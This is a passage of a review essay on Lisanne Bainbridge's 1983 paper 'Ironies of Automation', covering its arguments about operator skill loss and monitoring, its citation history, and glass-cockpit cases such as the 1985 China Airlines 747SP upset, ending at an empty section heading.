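# Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation": its reception and reassessment since 1983

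## What Bainbridge argued in 1983

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper about the people who run automated industrial plants. She argued that automating a process can enlarge the problems of its human operators, although designers usually automate to eliminate those problems. She wrote mainly about process control, the work of keeping a chemical plant, steelworks or power station producing what it should, and also took examples from aircraft cockpits. The paper appeared in *Automatica*, a journal for control engineers, so its readers were the people who design automatic systems rather than those who operate them.

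Bainbridge had presented an earlier version of the paper at a conference on human-machine systems in Baden-Baden, West Germany, in September 1982. Four international federations backed the conference, one each for automatic control, information processing, operational research and ergonomics. Johannsen and Rijnsdorp (1983) edited the proceedings, *Analysis, Design and Evaluation of Man–Machine Systems*.

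### Process control and the hope of the unmanned plant

Most industrial processes move slowly compared with a car or an aircraft. In *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, Bainbridge (1974) studied people who distributed electricity among the furnaces of a simulated steelworks. They made only nine or ten control actions an hour, and the difficulty was in following several variables at once, foreseeing changes and deciding early enough what to do about them. Once a designer automates the routine adjustments, the operator's work becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals for the automatic system and watching it without controlling the process directly. If something goes wrong, the operator must take control, and this moment is called the takeover.

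Designers had once hoped to do without the operator. Umbers (1976), in *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*, a thesis on the controllers of gas and electricity grids, wrote that early experience with computers had encouraged plans for an "unmanned plant". Some human factors researchers agreed, and Umbers quoted two who wrote in 1954 that man "is best when doing least". By the 1970s the hope had faded. Edwards and Lees had surveyed computers in the process industries and found functions that engineers could not easily automate but that operators performed well.

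According to *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024), the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1951 that designers should decide which of a system's functions to give to people and which to machines. Engineers came to call the resulting comparison the Fitts list. Bainbridge thought this method was no longer sufficient, and credited the objection to Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper on flight-deck automation, among others. The method doesn't address how the person and computer will work together afterwards, or how the person will maintain their skill and motivation.

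The operator's role had meanwhile become a public question after a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Strauch writes in *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, that the finding that operator errors had helped cause the accident led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing operators from such systems. He counts Bainbridge among the writers who explained why this would make matters worse. Her paper never names the accident, however, and its central points rest on research from before 1979. The accident probably did more to make engineers receptive to her ideas than to shape those ideas.

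### The designer's expectation

Bainbridge began by defining an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the "direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". Her paradox came from Bibby and colleagues, who had observed in 1975 that even highly automated systems, such as electricity networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. An automated system is therefore still a human-machine system. Bainbridge developed this into the irony that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

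Hollnagel and Dekker credit Bainbridge with a looser definition, under which an irony is a solution that makes a problem bigger. In her own wording, an irony is a result that reverses an expectation. The difference matters in arguments about whether automation has made things safer. A plant might have far fewer accidents after automation, and it would still be ironic that the operator whom the designer meant to make superfluous now has the hardest job there.

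Bainbridge was interested in the expectations of designers who consider operators unreliable and inefficient and therefore want to eliminate them. She saw two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures for this claim, explaining that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish it because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and experts may disagree about where an error began.

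Most of the paper is about the other irony, which is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are left over regardless of whether people do them well or whether they make a sensible job together, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the operator in doing them. In practice the operator has to watch the automatic system and, if it does not work properly, call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to find the fault.

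### What the operator has lost by the time of takeover

Bainbridge's main example is a step change, in which an operator moves the output of a process from one steady level to another. A practised operator brings the output smoothly and quickly to the new level with very few adjustments, while an unpractised operator makes it swing back and forth around the target.

The swinging comes from the delay between an adjustment and its effect. Control engineers call it open-loop control when the operator chooses a setting from knowledge of how the process will respond and then waits, and closed-loop control when the operator corrects according to each new reading. In a slow process, the latest reading reflects settings from some time ago. An operator who reacts to it corrects an error that an earlier adjustment is already removing, overshoots, and has to adjust again.

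Attwood (1969), in *The interaction between human and automatic control*, recorded a night of this at a paper mill. The machineman had to reduce the paper's weight from 22.9 to 21.3 pounds by closing the valve that feeds pulp to the machine. A change at such a valve typically has no effect for about three minutes, then needs some tens of minutes to take full effect. The machineman learned the weight only when a reel came off the machine, roughly every half-hour. He closed the valve just after ten in the evening. The next reel weighed 22.6 pounds, so he closed it further. The following reel was exactly right, but the one after it was much too light, at 20.2 pounds. He opened the valve, got 22.1 pounds, and closed it again. His adjustments kept the weight swinging until four in the morning, and the valve ended up exactly where he had first put it.

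Attwood then built a laboratory version in which volunteers had to control the temperature of water that reached the thermometer through a long pipe. One of the better subjects never brought the temperature under control on his first attempt and needed 70 minutes on his second. When Attwood let a fresh group adjust the control only once every five minutes, most of them succeeded on their first try. In an air-mixer experiment by Kragt and Landeweerd, which Umbers reviewed, people learned to wait between adjustments without being made to. They overshot the target in both directions as beginners, but after practice they moved the valve, waited, moved it back, waited again and finished with one slight correction.

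Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them, particularly the refinements of gain (how large an adjustment to make) and timing. A formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring an automated process may therefore be an inexperienced one now. If he takes over, he may set the process oscillating. He has to wait for feedback instead of anticipating how the process will respond, and a reading off the target may mean either that the plant is faulty or that he misjudged his last adjustment. He also has to counteract his own ineffective actions, which adds to his workload. When he takes over, something has probably gone wrong with the plant and calls for unusual actions, so he needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

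The early experiments support half of this reasoning, because they compare beginners with practised people and show convincingly that beginners oscillate. They do not follow practised operators through years of monitoring, and Bainbridge cited no source for the decay. Practice alone had also not taught Attwood's machineman to wait. His machine had no automatic controls, and by Attwood's account a machineman has made such changes hundreds if not thousands of times. In the discussion of Attwood's paper, an engineer named Bridge described an operator whose manual control changed after a computer was installed. The man had made as few adjustments as possible, but after watching the computer work the valve he made more and larger ones. He may have been copying the computer rather than forgetting.

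Bainbridge argued that knowledge fades in a similar way. An operator needs to understand the process to invent a strategy for an unfamiliar fault. But people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, as anyone who tries to recall an old school subject can confirm. Understanding also develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, so she doubted that people would retain much classroom theory without practical exercises. The experiments that Umbers reviewed partly support her view. In two of them, people who were given a scientific account of the apparatus controlled it no better than those who weren't, and in one they did markedly worse. However, Attwood found that papermakers improved once they had seen how slowly their process responded.

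Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of Bainbridge's day, using skills they had acquired before automation. Bainbridge therefore predicted that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills. If she was right, the loss of skill would stay hidden until the first generation retired.

A third loss, which she drew from her own research, happens much faster. In her study, five furnaces each ran through a cycle of about five hours and shared a limit on the power they could use in any half-hour. The controllers acted so seldom that a record of their actions revealed little about how they decided, so she had them think aloud. In quiet periods the experienced ones went from furnace to furnace, noted when each would enter its next stage and worked out how that would affect power demand. If they foresaw trouble, they chose the remedy in advance. When the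 change came, they often drew on thinking they had already done. Newcomers reacted to errors and only slowly learned to take future events into account.

By 1983 Bainbridge was calling this store of thinking the operator's working storage. It is the operator's current mental picture of the process and holds the results of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. *Processes underlying human performance*, a review she wrote in the 1990s and put online in 2021, describes how this picture grows in a cycle. Thinking about the task builds an overview, the overview determines what to think about next, and that thinking updates the overview.

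Operators need time to build a picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must take over suddenly does not have that time. He is out of the loop, meaning he has not been controlling the process and so lacks a current picture of it. If he must act quickly, he acts on minimal information. More practice does not solve this, since even a highly skilled operator lacks a picture if he was only watching five minutes ago. Bainbridge has since added that a screen showing the state of the plant will not supply one either, because operators build the picture by thinking about the task.

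Strauch places "Ironies of Automation" in the tradition of Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer who divided operators' behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based. Bainbridge has rejected that link. She learned her methods in the 1960s in Ted Crossman's research group at Oxford, and she held that Rasmussen's models left out how operators build an overview, which her account of takeover depends on. The 1983 text suggests that his influence was limited. She cited him on alarm systems and on his three levels of behaviour, but she doubted that the levels form a simple scale or that designers could safely match a display to an operator's overall level of skill.

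### Watching, checking and being bored

Bainbridge argued that these difficulties remain if the operator is asked only to watch and to call a supervisor when something looks wrong, because a supervisor who has not been practising either will have the same problem. Bainbridge also concluded from vigilance studies, such as the experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1950, that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. People therefore cannot do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely abnormalities, and an automatic alarm has to do it for them.

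Operators will not notice that an alarm has stopped working if the equipment has behaved well for a long time. Plants traditionally made operators keep a written log of readings to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Good automation can make monitoring even harder, because an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault and so may hide the trend until the fault is beyond what it can control.

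Bainbridge argued that even an operator who never tired could not properly check the computer's decisions. The plant installed the computer because it does the job better than he does. If its designers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them faster, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria than any person could, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly. A person can only judge, at some higher level, whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", she wrote. A designer could let the person follow along by making the computer decide more slowly and by more familiar methods, but this would sacrifice some of the efficiency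 that justified buying it.

She then described how such work affects people. The job is "very boring but very responsible", and it gives the operator no chance to acquire or keep the skills needed to handle that responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Workers who had lost their skilled tasks also insisted on high pay as the last sign of a status that the work no longer justified. Her evidence on health was weaker. A preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues had linked low stress to processes that people could control well, but it counted control through adequate automatic equipment as well as manual control. The study is therefore stronger evidence against bad automation than against automation in general.

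Bainbridge also saw ironies in the training and displays meant to help operators. The most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene and so do not get the practice in thinking about the process that frequent alarms provide. She speculated that a display could make the process too easy to follow. Research on memory by Fergus Craik suggested that people remember material better the more they have had to process its meaning. If a display is so clear that the operator need not think about the process, he might learn nothing from it and lack the knowledge he needs when conditions become abnormal.

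Her remedies were practical and mostly modest. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, alarms where someone must notice a rare event quickly, and a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that seemed unrealistic, regular practice on a simulator. For the longer term, she looked to designs in which the person keeps control and the computer advises, catches errors or takes over part of the load.

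### Predictions and arguments

Bainbridge did not number her ironies. Hollnagel and Dekker name only three, but her paper contains at least ten. Some are predictions about how people will perform, which experiments or accident records could contradict. Others are arguments about what a job consists of, which can't be settled by measuring performance.

| No. | Irony | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
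|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designers remove operators to remove error, and bring in errors of their own | Factual, but without published data in 1983 | Incident records that trace few problems to design |
| 2 | The effort to eliminate operators gives them the leftover tasks | Conceptual | Designers who choose the operator's tasks on purpose |
| 3 | Automation wears away the manual skill that takeover requires | Prediction about skill | Operators who keep their precision after long disuse |
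| 4 | Knowledge of the process fades, because only use maintains it | Prediction about skill | Sound diagnosis by people who have rarely practised it |
| 5 | The person who must act fastest has no current working storage | Prediction about takeover | Good rapid decisions by people who were only watching |
| 6 | Operators must watch for rare events, which people cannot do for much over half an hour | Prediction about attention | Reliable detection over long, quiet shifts |
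| 7 | A person must check a computer that decides better than the person | Conceptual | Decisions that are easier to check than to make |
| 8 | The job is boring and responsible, and gives no chance to earn the responsibility | Prediction about motivation | Supervisory jobs that people find absorbing |
| 9 | The most reliable systems need the most training | Follows from 3 and 4 | Skill and knowledge that last without practice |
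| 10 | The clearest display may teach the operator least | Speculation, open to test | Equal learning from clear and from demanding displays |

Bainbridge's predictions about takeover depend on the type of process and the time available. Working storage, the operator's current mental picture of the process, matters most when the process cannot simply be switched off, as with an aircraft in flight, and the operator has minutes to act. When a failure develops within seconds and without warning, as it can in a pressurised water reactor, Bainbridge thought this picture would be useless and only a reliable automatic response would work.

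The studies Bainbridge cited found that automation sometimes helps people and sometimes hinders them, and she did not predict that more of it always leaves them worse off. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

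The checker problem (7) differs from the predictions about skill and attention because better training does not solve it, and better computers make it worse by widening the gap between the computer's abilities and those of the person checking it. A falling accident rate does not show that the problem has been solved, since a plant can be very safe even if the person checking its computer contributes nothing to that safety. The argument is weakest in its assumption that checking a decision takes the same abilities as making it. Checking may be possible where someone can recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. Bainbridge partly conceded this when she allowed that operators might judge whether a decision is acceptable, but she did not explain how they would know.

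## How the paper became a standard text

Bainbridge first presented "Ironies of Automation" as an uninvited talk at the Baden-Baden conference, a type of talk she has since ranked at the bottom of academic publishing. *Automatica* received her manuscript in December 1982 and a revision in May 1983, and published it that November as a "Brief Paper". Read and Waterson (2023), in *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, wrote that it generally counts as one of the most highly cited papers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology.

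In 1987, Rasmussen, Duncan and Leplat reprinted the paper in their book *New Technology and Human Error*, which brought it to a second group of readers, people who studied why operators make mistakes. Hollnagel and Dekker call the reprint highly cited, and it is the only version in their references. Rasmussen's role as an editor may also have encouraged readers to count Bainbridge among his followers, a description she rejects.

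### Where the paper went

Aviation psychologists had little to adapt, because Bainbridge had already drawn on cockpit research. Other fields came to the paper later. In *The Ironies of Automation*, a 2020 post on the blog Human Factors 101, a consultant recalls first hearing of it in the late 1990s while working on European railways. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* (2012), applied it to financial trading and cloud computing as well as aviation. There is little evidence of its use in law. Strauch mentions a single paper, on the law of automation, whose title slightly alters Bainbridge's.

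The process industries still use the paper too. In March 2026, the ergonomist Neville Stanton based a talk on it at a seminar on alarms held by EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants.

Software engineers have been interested in her remedies as well as her warnings. Adrian Colyer (2020), in a blog post also called *Ironies of automation*, compared simulator practice with game days and chaos experiments, in which engineers rehearse failures or break parts of a running system. He also connected her point that automatic control can hide a developing fault with "gray failure", the software term for a fault that degrades a system without setting off its failure checks. One reader objected that software operators write the automation themselves, so they already understand it. Designers and operators were indeed different people in Bainbridge's plants, but writing the automation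 helps only the engineers who wrote it, and only while they remember how it works.

In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies the paper to office work that AI agents do under human supervision. He singles out Bainbridge's worry about later generations. Today's supervisors learned the work by doing it, but their successors will not have that chance.

At least one safety regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, has discussed the paper in its journal. *Five AI paradoxes*, a 2024 article there, describes the paper as a pioneering contribution and uses it to introduce Mica Endsley's ironies of artificial intelligence. The article is evidence that the regulator, which oversees safety in Norway's offshore industry, knows Bainbridge's argument. But it is an interview that places no duty on any company, and it is not evidence that the argument has changed the regulator's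 rules.

### Counting the citations

Strauch offers the fairest comparison with rival papers, because he took all his figures from Google Scholar in early November 2016. He found 1,800 works that cited Bainbridge, 564 that cited Wiener and Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), and 488 that cited Donald Norman's 1990 paper on automation design. Averaged over the years since each paper was published, that is about 55, 16 and 19 citations a year.

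Strauch also noticed ten new citing works within two weeks, a pace that would add 260 a year. Growth after Strauch's count was slower, averaging nearly 150 works a year, but it still accounted for more than a third of the 2,826 works that Read and Waterson found on Google Scholar in late 2023. They also checked Scopus, a database of selected journals, books and conferences, where annual citations grew between 2009 and 2019 and then stayed at about 70 to 80.

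In 2023 Scopus counted only 1,185 citations of the paper, well under half the Google Scholar figure at the time. Comparing Strauch's 2016 figure with the Scopus one would wrongly suggest that the paper had lost a third of its citations. Google Scholar searches the web for anything that looks scholarly, including theses, reports and preprints, and sometimes counts the same work twice. Crossref, where publishers register their articles, counts a citation only if the citing publisher has supplied the list of references and the reference has been matched to the registered article. A work that cites the 1987 reprint, as Hollnagel and Dekker's does, may therefore add nothing to Crossref's count for the 1983 article. Because of these differences, a Crossref total can be compared only with another Crossref total.

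### What Wiener and Curry had already said

Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA wrote their paper when airlines could already automate many of the tasks pilots did by hand. They asked whether airlines should, and suspected that cockpit automation might already have gone beyond the best level. But they also credited the ground proximity warning system, which the US Congress had required in 1974, with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain, and they expected automation to save large amounts of fuel.

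They argued mostly from cases. In March 1979 a twin-engined Nord 262 of Swift Aire Lines had just left Los Angeles when a broken hose caused an automatic device to falsely register a loss of power in the right engine. The device feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so that they gave no thrust. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, which came down in the Pacific with loss of life. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine, so the accident was an irony in exactly the sense that Bainbridge defined three years later.

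Wiener and Curry also had evidence on skill from pilot trainers. Copilots of highly automated wide-body jets often became captains on older, less automated aircraft, and trainers noticed that their flying had deteriorated. One training manager wrote that good first officers became inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the automated Lockheed L-1011, and that his airline had doubled their en-route training time. These are anecdotes, and Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost flying skill. But the trainers were describing experienced pilots whose flying had got worse, and Bainbridge offered no evidence of that kind.

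| Issue | Wiener and Curry, 1980 | Bainbridge, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual skill | It probably declines, but how fast is an open question | It declines without use, so a veteran may take over as a novice |
| Takeover | Is there a "warm-up" delay between watching and controlling? | Yes, because the operator has no current working storage |
| Very reliable equipment | Leaves little need for people to detect failures; middling reliability may be more dangerous | May need the greatest investment in training |
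| Checking the computer | Alarm logic may become too complex for crews to verify | Nobody can check, in real time, decisions that a computer makes better |
| Motivation | Does automation affect job satisfaction and prestige? | The job is boring and responsible, and workers defend their pay as a last sign of status |

Bainbridge cited Wiener and Curry three times: on the weakness of the Fitts list, on automatic systems that fail too gradually for anyone to notice, and on mistakes in setting up automatic equipment. She did not cite them on skill or motivation, where the papers overlap most. Shared reading may explain some of the overlap, since both papers drew on Edwards and Lees's 1974 edited collection on process control.

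Bainbridge disagreed most clearly with Wiener and Curry about reliability. They reasoned that if equipment almost never fails, it matters less whether people can detect a failure. She reasoned that operators would then have had no practice when a rare failure occurred. Elsewhere she mostly turned their questions into claims and traced the claims to a common cause, the tasks left over for operators.

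### Why Bainbridge's paper overtook it

Strauch suggests several reasons for Bainbridge's greater influence and thinks that they probably worked together. One is that she wrote about industrial systems in general while Wiener and Curry wrote only about aviation. Judging by the papers' stated aims, however, her subject was no wider than theirs. Bainbridge said that she was particularly concerned with process industries. Wiener and Curry invited readers to apply their points to air traffic control and nuclear power, and repeated the suggestion in the abstract of their journal version, published in *Ergonomics* in October 1980. But Bainbridge's wording is easier to apply to other fields. A reader of Wiener and Curry has to follow altitude preselectors, flight directors and head-up displays, whereas Bainbridge usually refers only to an operator, a process and a computer, so a banker or programmer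 can substitute their own system without learning anything about hers.

Strauch also thinks that readers in 1983 may have been more receptive to criticism of automation than readers in 1980. This is harder to believe, because both papers appeared after the accident at Three Mile Island, and a three-year difference can hardly explain why annual citations were still rising 25 years later. An early lead in citations might have grown because authors tend to cite what others cite, but only counts from the 1980s could show whether Bainbridge had one.

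The paper's brevity is a more plausible reason it became a standard text. Strauch counts less than three pages of text in Bainbridge's paper, compared with about twenty in the NASA edition of Wiener and Curry's. A short paper is easy to assign to students and to discuss in a blog post, but this one is not easy to skim. Friedrichsen notes that it has no bullet points or highlighted sections to help a hurried reader. His first post on it, which he describes as a 16-minute read, covers only the abstract and the first page and a half.

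The paper probably became a standard text mainly because of the form of its argument. Each irony is a small story about a designer whose plan backfires, and people can remember and repeat it without the evidence. Wiener and Curry put much of their material into lists of research questions and design guidelines, which are useful to a specialist but hard to retell. Bainbridge's title is also easy to adapt. Baxter, Strauch, Endsley, Hollnagel and Dekker, and the paper on automation law all borrowed it and cited her. Some of those citations may reflect the appeal of the phrase more than the use of her ideas, so the citation totals call for caution.

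### Being cited and causing research

Strauch sees Bainbridge's impact in research on people who are out of the loop, automation bias (following a computer's advice too readily), complacency, and mode awareness (knowing which setting of the automation is active). He adds research on adaptive automation, in which the computer takes on more or less of the work as conditions change, and on the loss of skill. But Bainbridge was summarising an active field, and her references show that several of these lines of research had begun before 1983. Seven of the thirty works she listed are chapters from a single 1981 volume on how people detect and diagnose system failures.

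Adaptive automation is the clearest example of a topic that researchers were studying before Bainbridge's paper. In 1979 Chu and Rouse tested a system in which the computer took over decisions once one other task was waiting if the person was steering by hand, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was steering. Research on the out-of-the-loop problem also began independently of Bainbridge. Strauch describes experiments in which Wickens and Kessel found that people noticed failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they watched an automatic one. Wiener and Curry had already raised the problem of complacency. Bainbridge quoted Sinaiko's 1972 observation about relying on a computer's judgement, which was that people let the computer do most of the assigning when work was light and overrode it when work was heavy. She said almost nothing about mode awareness beyond a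 remark from Enstrom and Rouse that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how.

Bainbridge has a stronger claim to originality in her arguments that designers leave operators the tasks they cannot automate, that working storage explains why sudden takeover is hard, and that checking a superior computer is an impossible job. Wiener and Curry develop none of these as fully. These arguments are mostly about how to think about the operator's role, so their influence is difficult to trace through experiments.

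Many citations of a famous paper also serve as acknowledgements. Janssen, Donker and colleagues, in *History and future of human-automation interaction* (2019), cite Bainbridge for the idea that automation changes how people work. Their evidence comes from a review by de Winter and colleagues of research on driver assistance, which found that drivers with automation were more likely to do other things and responded more slowly to alerts. That finding does not depend on Bainbridge's paper. Strauch also sees her influence in US government guidelines on automated vehicles, but the passage he quotes says only that a vehicle must convey its intentions and performance accurately to the driver, a conclusion many people could have reached without her.

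### Paraphrases and misreadings

Readers have restated the ironies in different ways. Human Factors 101 lists five, of which two are not in Bainbridge's paper: that adding automation to an existing system can make it more complex, and that automated work demands more skill in communication and decision-making. Janssen and colleagues refer to a single "irony of automation", that automation can radically change how people perceive or act. This leaves out the reversal of expectations that made it an irony. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority calls the ironies paradoxes, although Bainbridge defined the two words separately.

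The looser definition of irony that Hollnagel and Dekker attribute to Bainbridge probably comes from her abstract, where she wrote that automation "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator". Her own definition is printed just below that sentence. Hollnagel and Dekker are more exact when they say that she did not explicitly address the substitution assumption, the belief that a machine can replace a person in a task without changing the rest of the work. She did contradict it, though, by observing that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy ones.

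Readers also tend to drop Bainbridge's qualifications. She wrote that the operator's contribution "may be" more crucial in a more advanced system. Colyer leaves out the "may be" and says that more automation makes us more dependent on a highly skilled operator. Friedrichsen quotes both of her definitions correctly but cites her to support the view that automatic alarms are doomed to fail as a cure for inattention. Bainbridge saw the weakness of alarms but still recommended them, "if necessary even alarms on alarms".

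The most serious misreading is in Strauch's tribute. He quotes Bainbridge's statement that "reliable automatic response is necessary" and takes it to mean that operators need enough experience to respond automatically. Bainbridge was writing about failures that develop within seconds. She thought no operator could handle these, so the automatic response had to come from the machine. If engineers could not provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, the process should not be built.

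## Glass cockpits: new problems and the case for better feedback

When Bainbridge's paper appeared in 1983, airlines had just begun to fly aircraft with what pilots called glass cockpits, in which computer screens replaced most of the separate dials. Flight Safety Foundation (1989) listed the Boeing 757, 767 and 737-300 among the early civil examples, and put the Airbus A320 and Boeing 747-400 in a second generation. Pilots of these aircraft ran into difficulties that Bainbridge had barely mentioned. Several researchers concluded that poor feedback and design caused these difficulties, rather than automation as such.

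### Screens, a flight computer and many modes

The flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route and can steer the aircraft along it, mattered more than the screens. With so much of the work automated, two pilots could fly an airliner that would once have needed a flight engineer as well. According to FlightGlobal, the change was contentious enough that Boeing designed a three-crew version of the 767 flight deck in case unions or regulators insisted on it. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013) write in *Flying by the seat of their pants* that pilots once learned to aviate, navigate and communicate, and now learn to aviate, communicate and manage systems.

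Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, described two ways a pilot can instruct the automation on the Boeing 737-300. The pilot can type a whole flight path, with its route, altitudes and speeds, into a keyboard unit and let the computer follow it, or dial a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, into a panel below the windscreen. Either way, the pilot must also select a mode, a setting that determines which targets the automation follows and how.

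Modes can also change without a pilot's command. When the aircraft reaches its target altitude, the automation switches from climbing to holding that altitude. It may also switch modes to protect the aircraft. If a pilot requests too steep a climb and the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system drops the requested rate and changes to a different climb mode. The aircraft may then climb at a very different rate. The only notice is a short label on one of the displays, and the automation's new target may be on a page of the keyboard unit that neither pilot has open.

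### The China Airlines upset of 1985

The best-known case for better feedback comes from an aircraft with conventional instruments rather than a glass cockpit. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles with 274 people on board. It had a flight engineer, but its automatic systems had flown it for most of the ten hours since Taipei. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what happened from the flight recorder.

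After some turbulence, the computer that controlled the speed moved the throttles forward. Three engines responded, but the right outer one did not. About a minute and a half later it flamed out (stopped burning fuel). The left side now had more thrust than the right, which pushed the nose to the right. A pilot would counter this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could not control the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, by up to about 23 degrees, to hold the right wing up.

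| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | 250 knots |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left | 243 knots |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left | falling |
| 10:13:58 | at or near the limit | wings level | falling |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right | 225 knots |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right | 221 knots |

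For more than a minute after the wheel reached its limit, the autopilot could do nothing more to stop the roll. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, losing 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after he came out of the cloud and could see the horizon. The dive had torn away parts of the tail, but everyone survived, and only two people were seriously injured.

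Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a developing failure. The NTSB used similar language, writing that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. But it put most of the blame on the captain, who became preoccupied with the engine and the falling airspeed and stopped monitoring his other instruments. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. According to his training manual, he should have trimmed the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disconnected the autopilot. He used no rudder before he lost control, and he disconnected the autopilot only when the aircraft was banked at 64 degrees.

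### Norman's argument

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made this accident the first of three cases in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), a paper the Royal Society in London published in 1990. He accepted that automation often leaves crews out of the loop but denied that automation was the cause. He argued that crews lacked continual feedback and interaction, and that they could lack it with or without an autopilot.

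His second case therefore involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, killing its captain. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low and got no answer, but he did not intervene. The captain seldom answered such calls and often flew low. He was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. The captain was incapacitated, and may already have been dead from a heart attack. United Airlines had run simulations in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation during the approach, and a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground.

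The third case ended better. A three-engined airliner was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot was quietly compensating for the growing imbalance. The flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel gauge reading that he could not explain. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, and meanwhile saw that the control wheel was turned to one side. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll, which confirmed the imbalance.

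Norman then asked his readers to imagine one captain who hands control to an autopilot and another who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. For either captain, the arrangement is a kind of automation. But while an autopilot would correct more and more without alerting the captain, a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably mention it, and the captain would start looking for the cause.

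In a narrow sense the information was available in all three cases. The autopilot in the 747 turned the wheel in front of the captain. Norman argued that nobody and nothing drew attention to the information. He wanted feedback closer to the running commentary of an experienced crew, rather than more alarms, which already irritated crews and often went off without good reason. He admitted that nobody knew how to build such feedback. A programmer could easily write a warning for excessive wheel movement or for a fuel leak, but the next accident would involve a different system and a different anomaly.

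Norman also explained why designers leave feedback out. An engineer's task is finished once the device performs its function, and it can do that without showing how hard it is working. From this he drew what he called a different irony, that the trouble came from automation not being powerful enough, rather than from the "overautomation" people blamed. Automation could take over control in normal conditions, but it could neither handle every abnormality nor give feedback on what it was doing. Norman concluded that designers should make it either less intelligent or more so.

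The official report only partly supports Norman's account of the 747 case. Norman wrote that the crew was unaware of the developing problem and had too little time once the autopilot reached its limit. According to the NTSB, the flight engineer told the captain that the engine had failed, the captain ordered a restart, and the crew had more than three minutes in which to act. But they did not know how far the autopilot had turned the wheel to keep the wings level. A spoken warning at the limit would have given the captain 67 seconds, which might well have been enough. However, the instrument showing the plane's bank angle was working, and it was right beside the airspeed indicator he was staring at. Better feedback would have had to draw his attention away from the airspeed indicator as well as give him information.

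The thought experiment has a weakness too, because it changes two things at once. The first officer not only talks but also flies by hand, so he notices the growing pressure on the wheel because he is holding it. The NTSB likewise said that the captain would probably have been more alert to the imbalance if he had disconnected the autopilot as soon as the engine trouble began and flown the aircraft himself. Norman planned a formal experiment, but when he wrote he had only an informal trial in a NASA simulator, in which the flight engineer missed the position of the wheel even though he had read the report of the fuel leak. The trial shows that the wheel was a poor signal, but not that a better signal would have worked as well as flying by hand.

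Norman and Bainbridge were closer on remedies than his title suggests. She too had recommended that automatic systems monitor what they control for unusual movements, and that they fail obviously. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, turned the idea into a design philosophy in 1991. He reasoned that pilots who are responsible for a flight must be in command of it, that to command they must be involved, and that to be involved they must be informed. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, still defends this position. It lists what a crew should be able to learn from the automation, including its current targets, its limits in reaching them, and whether it is approaching an operational boundary, which was the information missing from the China Airlines cockpit.

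### What glass-cockpit crews reported

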